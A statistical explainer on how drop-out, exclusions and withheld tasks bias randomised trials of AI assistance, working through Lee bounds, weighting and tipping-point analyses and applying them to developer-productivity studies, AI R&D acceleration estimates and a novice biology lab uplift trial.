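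Lee also describes how analysts can proceed without assuming monotonicity, using earlier work by Zhang and Rubin. In the invented trial, only 10 people left the AI group, so AI drove out at most 10 in every 100. At least 65 of the 75 control finishers would also have finished with AI. The analyst must now find the extremes for 65 people in each group.

In the best case for AI, the AI group's 65 people include all 60 successes (92%), while the control group's 65 include all 30 failures and only 35 successes (54%), so AI raises the success rate by 38 points. In the worst case, the AI group's 65 include all 30 failures (54% succeed), while the control group's 65 include all 45 successes (69%), so AI lowers the success rate by 15 points. This range is wider than the worst-case bounds for everyone because the analyst doesn't know which people are among the 65 in each group.

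An analyst can use pre-test data to tighten Lee bounds by computing them separately for people with high and low pre-test scores and then averaging them. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) cites Lee's proof that this never raises the upper bound. For example, if the extra finishers in the AI group all had low pre-test scores and few low scorers in that group succeeded, the analyst can rule out the possibility that all the extra finishers succeeded.

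Lee suggests a limited test of monotonicity for trials in which equal shares of each group finish. If monotonicity holds, the finishers in the two groups should have had similar pre-test scores and backgrounds. A clear difference would be evidence against monotonicity. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence for it, since people who stay because of AI and people who leave because of it may look alike on everything the researchers recorded.

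*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of structuring people's work with AI, reports Lee bounds for two tasks. Fewer people in the treatment group produced usable results, so the researchers removed 24% of the controls on one task and 29% on the other. On the first task, the treatment group scored 4.96 points lower, with bounds from -7.01 to -3.34. Drop-out cannot explain that loss if monotonicity holds. On the second task, the treatment group scored 0.77 points higher, but the bounds ran from -1.58 to +1.90, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The researchers are also less sure that monotonicity holds for the second task.

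### Giving more weight to people like those who left

Inverse-probability weighting produces a single estimate instead of a range. It gives each finisher a weight equal to one divided by the chance that someone like them would finish. If half of the beginners finish, each one who does counts twice.

Suppose that a pre-test in the invented trial divided each group into 50 stronger and 50 weaker people.

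| Group | Started | Finished | Succeeded | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, stronger | 50 | 45 | 36 | 1.11 | 40 |
| Control, weaker | 50 | 30 | 9 | 1.67 | 15 |
| AI, stronger | 50 | 45 | 40 | 1.11 | 44.4 |
| AI, weaker | 50 | 45 | 20 | 1.11 | 22.2 |

The weighted success rates are 55% for the control group and 66.7% for the AI group, so the effect is 11.7 points. This is larger than the 6.7 points among finishers because mostly weaker people dropped out of the control group, and weighting restores their share to half of the group.

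The result is correct if results are missing at random, meaning that the missing people would have done as well as finishers from the same row of the table. If the weaker controls who left were the ones making the least progress, the 55% figure for controls is still too high and AI helped by more than 11.7 points. Weighting also fails if nobody of a certain type finishes, because there is no one to count more heavily. If only one or two finish, their results can dominate the estimate.

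The What Works Clearinghouse's *Acceptable Methods for Addressing Missing Data* requires analysts to estimate the chance of a missing result separately for each group, or at least to account for each person's group in the estimate. In the example, 60% of the weaker controls finished, compared with 90% of the weaker people with AI. Using a single rate of 75% for both would give too little weight to the weaker controls and too much to the weaker people with AI.

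Multiple imputation, another common method, fills each gap with several plausible values predicted from the recorded data, then combines the results. In its usual form it relies on the same assumption as weighting, and Hazewinkel and colleagues warn that the method may give biased estimates when outcomes are missing not at random.

### What would it take to overturn the result?

A tipping-point analysis works backwards. It calculates how well or badly the missing people would have had to do to change the conclusion, and asks whether that is believable. In the invented trial, the benefit disappears when

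15 + 10a - 25c = 0, or c = 0.6 + 0.4a

If the people missing from the AI group would have succeeded as often as its finishers (a = 2/3), the missing controls would have needed a success rate of 87% to cancel the benefit, compared with 60% among the control finishers. A rate that high would be very hard to believe if exit interviews showed that most of the missing controls had been stuck.

The finding is less secure if everyone missing from the AI group would have failed (a = 0). The missing controls would then have needed a success rate of only 60%, the same as the controls who stayed. To decide between these cases, researchers need to know why people left the AI group, even though it lost only 10.

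### An experiment that excluded mostly control participants

Liu and colleagues ran into this problem in the experiments that found people did worse on their own after a few minutes with an AI assistant. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In the first, they asked everyone to solve 12 fraction problems and let a random half consult an assistant based on GPT-5 that had the answers. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three final problems.

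The researchers excluded participants who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. The second rule was meant to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions. But the AI group could copy the answers, so almost all the weak participants it removed were in the control group.

| Experiment | AI group: assigned, kept | Control group: assigned, kept | Final problems solved, AI | Final problems solved, control |
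|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 191, 185 | 163, 120 | 57% | 74% |
| 2. Fractions | 349, 308 | 318, 277 | 71% | 77% |
| 3. Reading | 104, 85 | 97, 83 | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment excluded 3% of the AI group and 26% of the control group. This 23-point difference far exceeds the What Works Clearinghouse limits. Excluding participants has the same effect on the estimate as their dropping out. As in the appendix's example, removing the control group's weakest members makes the AI group look worse. Here that exaggerates the harm from having used AI, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

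A rough version of Lee's method would remove 24% of the remaining AI group to match the control group's losses. If those were its lowest scorers, the published average and spread imply that the rest solved between 73% and 75% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the control group. The exclusions could therefore account for the entire 17-point gap.

In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the problem by testing everyone on three easy fraction questions before telling them which group they were in. They kept only people who solved at least one and passed the attention check, which excluded 41 people from each group, or 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. The gap on the final problems fell to 6 points but remained statistically significant. Some of that fall may come from other changes, since they also gave the control group a panel of worked examples and then removed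 it.

As a further check, Liu and colleagues kept only participants who had solved all three easy fractions. Among them, the AI group solved 78% of the final problems and the controls 85%. The published counts for this check don't add up. Excluding 207 of 349 people leaves 142 in the AI group, not the 143 reported, and excluding 173 of 318 leaves 145 controls, not 140. If the five missing controls had solved none of the final problems, the control average would still be 82%, but the difference might no longer be statistically significant.

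The third experiment used reading questions and one pre-test question. 85 people remained in the AI group and 83 in the control group. The researchers dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group to equalise the numbers, but this only narrowed the gap from 13 points to 11.

That check should have matched the groups on the share of participants who remained. The AI group had lost the larger share (18%, compared with 14%), so Lee's method would remove about four controls instead. Even if all four had perfect scores, removing them would lower the control average by only about half a point, so the result also holds under the correct check.

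The experiments also measured how often people skipped a final problem, as a sign of giving up. The AI group skipped more often in all three (20% against 11%, 10% against 7%, and 8% against 1%), but the second difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that AI reduced persistence with fractions therefore comes mainly from the experiment with the uneven exclusions.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly used the assistant to get answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 89% for those who said they hadn't used it. The three subgroups had similar pre-test scores, but people chose how to use the assistant. Comparing only the answer-seekers with the whole control group has the same weakness as comparing only the people who finished, because it keeps a self-selected part of one group.

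### When only impossible scores would reverse the result

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a study by a different team, used a tipping-point analysis. It compared two versions of an AI facilitator that joined three-person text conversations. In the first study, 432 people had a facilitator that followed instructions written by the researchers. In the second, 462 people had one that followed 53 rules an AI system had worked out from the earlier conversations. People were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

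The second facilitator spoke less, and people reported less friction in their groups. But they rated it 3.66 on a five-point scale for making the discussion productive, compared with 3.96 for the first. The researchers then asked whether missing ratings could have produced this gap.

They first gave every missing rating in both studies the maximum score of 5. This raised the first facilitator's average to 4.15 and the second's to 3.99, so the second was still behind. For the second to reach 4.15, its missing ratings would have had to average 5.65, which is above the maximum. They would have had to average 5.31 for satisfaction with the facilitator and 5.09 for comfort with it, which are also impossible.

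These figures also show how many ratings were missing. Filling the gaps with 5s can raise an average from 3.96 to 4.15 only if about 18% of the ratings are missing, and from 3.66 to 3.99 only if about 25% are. That contradicts the paper's claim that retention was, if anything, higher in the second study. Drop-out especially affects groups of three, because the main analysis kept only groups that completed all three tasks. If 9% of people leave independently of one another, about a quarter of the groups are incomplete.

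The required scores are impossible only because the researchers also assigned a rating of 5 to the people missing from the first study. If those people had instead given the same average rating as everyone else in their study, the missing ratings in the second study would need to average about 4.9 to close the productivity gap. That is possible, but nearly everyone missing from the second study would have had to give the facilitator full marks, when those who stayed gave it an average of 3.66.

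Drop-out is therefore unlikely to explain the lower productivity rating, but the two studies recruited different people, and those in the second expected less of AI facilitators before they had worked with one. Adjusting for these expectations reduced the productivity gap from 0.30 points to about 0.21, and the differences in satisfaction and comfort were no longer statistically significant.

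## What happens when participants refuse to work without AI?

When people refuse to work without AI, a trial loses the tasks on which they expect AI to help most, so it will probably understate the benefit. METR, whose 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, had this problem when it repeated the experiment with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data were an unreliable measure of how much AI was helping.

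### The second trial

METR began the trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. They had a median of ten years' experience and worked on their own open-source projects. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. As before, METR chose at random whether developers could use AI for each task they submitted. By then, many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can work on a task for some time without supervision.

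| Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | -4% | -15% to +9% |

Neither estimate from the second trial is statistically distinguishable from zero. The change from +19% to -18% is harder to attribute to chance, since a gap that wide would arise about one time in 40 if AI's effect had stayed the same. But this compares all 16 original participants with the ten who agreed to come back. A fairer comparison would be between those ten people's later results and their own earlier ones.

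The new recruits' projects included some that were smaller and less mature. Becker and colleagues had thought in 2025 that AI might help more with small new projects, but the estimated gain was smaller for the new recruits than for returning developers. Chance could easily explain this difference, since the new recruits' whole interval lies inside the returning developers' interval.

### Who and what went missing

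A growing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves. Those who declined to enrol are not in the data. METR also found it harder to keep those who joined. Their leaving would count as attrition in a trial that randomised people, but METR randomised individual tasks, so the tasks lost when a developer left were mostly ones that had not yet been assigned to either condition.

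Other developers stayed but held tasks back. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The share of tasks they held back could be much smaller or, for a few people, larger. One participant avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. This too affected who enrolled and which issues they submitted, before anything was randomly assigned. Hourly pay partly compensates people for working slowly. For the developer who avoided 20-hour issues, being assigned to work without AI meant 18 extra hours, for which METR would have paid $2,700 at the old rate and $900 at the new one. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes rising expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals. But the pay and the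 tools both changed between the two trials, so the results alone cannot show how much each contributed.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Because these tasks were lost after random assignment, and more often from the group without AI, this is differential attrition. If the abandoned tasks were mostly the slowest ones, losing them made AI look less useful than it was. Lee bounds suit this case if being allowed to use AI never stopped anyone from finishing a task.

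Researchers cannot use bounds to correct for tasks that participants withheld before assignment. To calculate bounds, researchers start with all the tasks they assigned and allow for the results missing from each group. Withheld tasks were never assigned to a group, and researchers cannot tell from the results on the submitted tasks how different the withheld ones were.

### How withheld tasks lower the estimate

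Suppose developers have 100 tasks of equal length. AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, so the true average saving is 25%.

| Share of the 30 high-saving tasks withheld | Tasks in the trial | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 25% |
| Half | 85 | 19% |
| All | 70 | 10% |

The middle figure is (70 × 10 + 15 × 60) / 85, or 18.8%. In every row, the trial's estimate is correct for the tasks it contains. Recruiting ten times as many developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an average over the wrong set of tasks.

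The gap widens if the withheld tasks are also long, like the 20-hour issues. If each of the 30 tasks takes ten times as long by hand as each of the 70, AI saves about half of the hours the developers would have worked without it. A trial without those 30 tasks still measures a saving of 10%.

### Is METR's estimate a lower bound?

METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true benefit. The rules of the trial give this some support, because developers could choose not to use AI even on tasks where it was allowed. Only those who wanted to use AI stood to lose from the random assignment, so developers who thought it was useless had little reason to stay away or hold tasks back.

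However, the people who refuse to work without AI may overrate it, as the developers in the first trial were wrong about their own speed. If so, AI may not save much time on the missing tasks.

METR's argument would still hold if developers were generally too optimistic about AI. If every developer overestimates the saving by 40 percentage points on every task, the tasks where they predict the largest savings are still the ones where AI helps most. The argument fails only if developers cannot tell which tasks AI helps with most, or if the people who are keenest on AI gain no more from it than others do.

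Using data METR released, the blogger TFD (2026) found in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. Before random assignment, developers had predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. On tasks where they expected AI to save at least an hour, the estimated saving was 12%, compared with 5% on the rest.

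This fits METR's view, but it is weak evidence. TFD did not estimate the uncertainty, and chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimenting, favoring cutoffs that gave larger differences. An hour saved is also an odd threshold for a percentage saving, because it includes a ten-hour task that a developer expects to take nine hours with AI (a 10% saving) but excludes a 50-minute task expected to take five minutes (a 90% saving).

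TFD also estimated the effect for each developer, and the highest was a saving of 25%. These estimates are very noisy because each person had about 14 tasks, so the model pulls each one towards the average. The real spread between developers could be wider or narrower than it appears.

To roughly estimate the effect of selection, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, that the missing tasks resembled those with large predicted savings, and that the missing developers resembled the one who gained most. This gave an average saving of about 20%. TFD deliberately leaned towards high figures, but the true saving could still be higher because the estimate relies on tasks that people were willing to submit. They may withhold tasks on which they expect far larger savings, such as the 90% saved if AI cuts a task from 20 hours to two.

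If a share w of equally long tasks is missing, and AI would save s per cent on them, the true average saving is

(1 - w) × 6 + w × s

| Share of tasks missing | Saving of 12% on them | Saving of 50% | Saving of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| 30% | 8% | 19% | 31% |
| 50% | 9% | 28% | 48% |

METR believes that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which suggests that the upper rows are closer to the truth. Nobody has measured which column is right. The true saving could be close to the estimate or several times as large.

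This lower bound could also be wrong by chance. Weighting METR's two estimates by precision and combining them gives a range from about 17% faster to 5% slower, so even on the submitted tasks, AI may have made no difference or slowed developers slightly. The bound is also doubtful because the pay cut may have driven away busy, well-paid developers, and there is no strong reason to assume that AI helps them more than it helps others.

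Timing errors could push the estimate either way. Some developers told METR that they found it hard to report how long a task took with an agent, because they often worked on something else while the agent ran. Suppose a task would take an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends ten minutes giving instructions, leaves the agent alone for 40 minutes and spends ten minutes checking the result. The data would show no time saved if the developer recorded the whole hour, but a 67% saving if they recorded only the 20 minutes of attention.

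Both answers are defensible, because the hour matters to a user waiting for a bug fix and the 20 minutes matter to an employer paying for the developer's attention. But if a developer records 20 minutes and forgets the effort of switching between tasks, AI will look better than it is. METR judged this timing problem less severe than the refusals, which seems reasonable for late 2025, but it will matter more as developers run more agents at once.

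Some developers also attempted different kinds of tasks when they had agents, or produced work of a different quality. AI may save 90% of the time on a task that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, but that saving is worth little. METR's lower bound is therefore fairly convincing for speed but much less so for the value of people's work. METR calls the data only very weak evidence on how much the benefit grew after early 2025.

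### Estimating the benefit without a control group

METR has also tried methods that don't require anyone to work without AI. These avoid the refusals, but they replace measurements of work without AI with something else, usually a guess.

For *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026), Amy Deng of METR collected 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff in January 2026. She used GPT-5 to estimate, from a condensed version of each session, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. Deng divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent, counted in ten-minute windows containing at least one typed message. The resulting ratios ranged from 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

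Deng regards these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The sessions contain only work that people chose to give to AI, so the sample is biased in the opposite direction from METR's trial, which lost much of that work. One staff member reviewed eight code changes and judged that about three and a half would not have happened without AI. Gains on coding also shrink when averaged over a whole day. Someone who codes for four hours at four times the usual speed and then sits in meetings for four hours has done 20 hours of work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times.

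The estimates of time without AI are also uncertain. Deng had only 34 human estimates to check them against, and GPT-5's estimates were usually longer. The count of human time may be too low, because someone who reads the AI's output for half an hour without typing appears not to be working.

The staff member with the largest gain ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Deng suggests that trials that time one task at a time may miss a benefit of doing several at once. There were only seven people, so the pattern could equally reflect one unusual person's work.

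METR also asked workers to estimate AI's effect themselves, surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR asked about speed and value separately because AI can quickly build something that would have taken days by hand but hardly matters to the project, such as an interactive dashboard.

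Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. The rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts, who were also in the sample. Nobody had to give up AI to answer, but people with strong views on it were probably more willing to complete a long questionnaire, which would also make the sample selective. METR paid about 70% of respondents, an average of $200 each. Unlike the Danish researchers who studied pay records, METR reports no test of whether willingness to respond affected its results.

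The answers give some reason to doubt the reported gains. Respondents recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At that time, METR's first trial was finding that AI slowed down other developers, who also felt faster. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

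The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. That fits with developers refusing to work without AI for $50 an hour. But the question was hypothetical, and METR, which had an AI model estimate the salaries, considers the result weak.

Another approach is to estimate AI's effect from how much people produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates, that this implied coding agents had more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic achieved. Others at METR disagree. If half of a researcher's job is something other than coding, and AI cannot speed up that half, then even instant coding could at most double research output. Most of the extra code would then have to be of little use. Kwa's conclusion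 therefore depends on how far more code can make up for a shortage of the other things research needs.

### A company compared with its own past

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the development of AI. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

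Nobody can refuse or drop out of a comparison like this, because it follows Anthropic's models rather than a group of volunteers. It also captures gains that a trial of separate tasks would miss, such as those from reorganising a research team. But there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare against, so METR had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused, and put the share at perhaps 80%.

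Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

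If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its starting level. That figure is not comparable with a trial result, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in 2024 and 2025. It describes the gain over working with earlier AI, while METR's developer trials compare working with AI to working without it.

METR had other evidence that it found more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it, saying it could help competitors. Much of what METR saw could be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR did not simply accept employees' beliefs about their own productivity. A few months earlier, in a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing.

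### Random assignment between two AI models

METR has since returned to random assignment, without asking anyone to work unaided. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

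Since everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back the work where AI would help most. Counting only the time people spent actively working also avoids confusion over how to record time spent waiting for an agent. Developers who would not give up AI for a day may accept an older model, although that could change as the gap between models grows.

Comparing two models doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working by hand. If Opus 4.6 doubles someone's speed on this task, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast as they would be by hand, but if Opus 4.6 makes no difference, Fable 5 makes them only 1.8 times as fast. The pilot cannot distinguish these cases. It also covers only one task, which is unusually easy to measure because anyone can time a script. Eight hours is too short to find out whether the newer model's lead would grow or shrink as people got used to it.

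## What have the biology trials shown about time and drop-out?

The largest biology trial found no clear benefit from AI after eight weeks, and drop-out does not explain that result. The trial is much weaker evidence about novelty effects. Among people who had AI, opinion of it fell over the weeks, but their tasks were also changing, so we can't tell whether the benefit itself shrank.

### Why researchers test novices

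Few people have the skills to make a dangerous virus, but many more could attempt it if AI could replace years of training. AI models already do better than most specialists on written tests. In an essay for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But laboratory work also takes dexterity and judgement that people normally acquire by practice, so good written advice may not be enough for a beginner.

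Researchers therefore give novices harmless tasks that call for similar skills, and compare those who have AI with those who have only the internet. Underestimating AI is the more serious mistake here, because a developer may then release a model without the safeguards it needs. Employers worry more about overestimating AI and wasting money on licences. Anything that makes AI look less useful than it is, such as struggling people leaving the control group, therefore matters more than usual in these trials.

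### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone a four-hour course in using AI. They then randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone.

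The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each, or 156 hours. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions for reaching them. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and the companies' safety classifiers were off. The staff assessing the results did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which together serve as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group and five in the control group succeeded at all three.

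| Task | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant.

### Why the trial could have missed a real benefit

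So few people completed the core tasks that the main comparison is very imprecise. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, says that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its success rate to 7.8%, above the control group's.

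The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results. The median predictions were also too high, at 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' predictions were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

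With only 6.6% of the control group succeeding, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 17% in the AI group. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, to a rate of about 12%.

The results also depended on a few able people. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt virus production. If success at virus production had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about 2% of the control group (12% of 18%) would have completed all three tasks. The actual figure was three times that, so the same few people tended to succeed at everything. Chance could have decided the outcome by placing more of them in one group than the other.

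Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI would make success at a similar task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices can do a task without AI, that means about 14% could do it with AI, though anything from 7% to 26% is plausible. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it uses far more of the evidence than an analysis of only the nine people who completed the core tasks.

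They also split the four main tasks into smaller steps. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, and the modelled probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to show up again at each later step.

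### How much did drop-out matter?

Sixty-four people in each group attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The other 25 (13 with AI and 12 without) left early or missed too many sessions. Average attendance was 37 sessions, which is high for a study that took four hours every weekday. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, whereas the public-sector field experiment that lost a quarter of its participants offered nothing for finishing.

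Hong and colleagues included all 153 people in the main analysis and counted anyone who left before completing a task as not having completed it. They also ran a per-protocol analysis of the 128 people who met the attendance rule. The two analyses led to different conclusions about growing cells.

| Analysis | AI group | Control group | Risk ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
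| Met the attendance rule | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if AI made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. By that standard, AI's benefit was significant in the second analysis but not in the first. Yet the risk ratio (the AI group's success rate divided by the control group's) barely changed, and its confidence interval only moved from 0.97–1.62 to 1.02–1.63.

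The AI group had 11 more successes than the control group in both analyses. The 25 people who did not meet the attendance rule included two successes from each group, so excluding them removed 11 failures from the AI group and 10 from the control group. The P value fell because a lead of 11 is less likely to arise by chance among 128 people than among 153, not because there was new evidence about AI.

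Even the second result is borderline. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect a benefit but not harm. They registered that choice in advance, but the more common two-sided test would give P values of about 0.10 and 0.05. They also tested four tasks without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them, and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance that at least one result would be statistically significant.

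Which analysis is better depends on the question. The first suits most purposes, but a participant who left for a summer job might have persisted if they had been determined to cause harm. The AI group's observed lead was 13.6 percentage points. If we treat the outcomes of the 21 people who neither met the attendance rule nor succeeded as unknown, the lead could be anywhere from 0.4 to 27.9 points. Drop-out could account for nearly all of the observed lead, but only if everyone missing from the control group would have succeeded and everyone missing from the AI group would have failed.

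There is little sign that drop-out skewed the groups' earlier biology experience. Excluding the people who left changed the average experience score from 5.0 to 4.6 (out of 30) in the AI group and from 4.4 to 4.3 in the control group. This is more reassuring than the fact that nearly equal numbers left each group.

Drop-out mattered even less for the main outcome. All nine people who completed the core tasks had met the attendance rule. If those who dropped out had stayed and succeeded at the same rate as the rest, each group would have had about one more success. The low success rate weakened this trial far more than drop-out did.

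The attendance rule also admitted anyone who finished all five tasks early, however few sessions they attended. This selects people partly by their results, which would favour whichever group worked faster. It appears to have made no difference in this trial, because all 128 people qualified on attendance.

The researchers blocked AI on the control group's devices and network, but four of the 76 controls admitted using it during the study. Excluding these four did not change any conclusion. Another seven did not say whether they had used AI because they had withdrawn or lost contact, so drop-out also leaves a small gap in the evidence on how many controls used it.

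METR's programmers had avoided working without AI, but the novices had no existing habit of using AI for laboratory work. However, the trial excluded anyone who refused random assignment, so people determined to use AI may be missing from both groups.

Each missing person matters more in a smaller trial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small test of planning by novices that excluded one participant for not completing the study. If that person quit because the task was too hard, the result should have been counted as a failure.

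### What changed over the eight weeks?

The evidence that AI made people faster seems clearer than the evidence that it made them more likely to succeed. Half of the AI group had succeeded at growing cells after about 31 days, compared with 45 days for the control group. In the warm-up task, half of the AI group had succeeded after two days and half of the control group after three, but by the end of the trial the groups' success rates were only four percentage points apart.

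A short study can also mislead for reasons unrelated to novelty. If both groups would eventually succeed at an easy task, a study that stops early measures the AI group's head start and overstates its final advantage. On a hard task, stopping early may instead understate the advantage. Eight weeks is long for an uplift study, but it is little time to learn molecular biology, and most participants were still far from finishing the harder tasks when the trial ended. They could not begin measuring RNA until the 23rd session, which left them at most 17 sessions for it. The AI group had generally got further on the harder tasks by the end. With another two months, that lead might have turned into more completed tasks, or the control group might have caught up.

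Hong and colleagues also asked participants about AI in weeks 2 and 8. Over that time, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The first change may reflect novelty wearing off. Weariness with the trial is an unlikely explanation, since the control group should have become just as weary, and the two groups reported similar effort and frustration. But people's beliefs are a poor guide to their performance, as METR's first trial showed, and the novices may have underrated the help they got.

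The work had also changed by week 8. AI gave people usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong answers about assembling DNA. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI and found frequent incorrect advice. The AI group may simply have learned that the tool was unreliable for part of the work, which would be an improvement in AI literacy.

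Another problem is that if the participants were most excited in the first few days, the excitement may have faded before the researchers first asked about it. Many were probably not new to chatbots anyway, and all of them had just spent four hours practising with one. The control group was judging AI without being able to try it, so its growing faith in AI may reflect how hard the tasks were more than what AI could have done.

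To detect a novelty effect on performance, the researchers would have needed to compare the two groups on similar tasks early and late in the trial, but they did not set any task both early and late. Everyone also began on the same date, so they could not compare experienced AI users with newcomers in the same week.

Participants also got access to new models during the trial: GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. If these models were better, they should have raised people's opinion of AI, so the fall in belief probably happened despite them. They arrived too late to have much effect on the final results.

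The trial therefore measured how much mid-2025 AI helped people who had at most eight weeks' practice at using it for laboratory work. Both the AI and people's skill at using it could have improved since. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models gave more accurate advice in 2026. The forecasters were still cautious after learning the trial's results. Parry and colleagues report that the forecasters' median prediction for the AI group was 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in a repeat in 2030.

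It is also unclear how well the novices used AI. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help an AI model diagnose a failed experiment. According to the essay for METR, many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, and nobody yet knows whether trials like this overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. They take this as evidence against a simple link between use and results, but it is weak evidence because their estimate is compatible with heavier users having anything from 0.7 to 2.7 times the odds of success. People who are stuck also tend to ask more questions, which would hide a benefit from use.

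### Novices working at a computer

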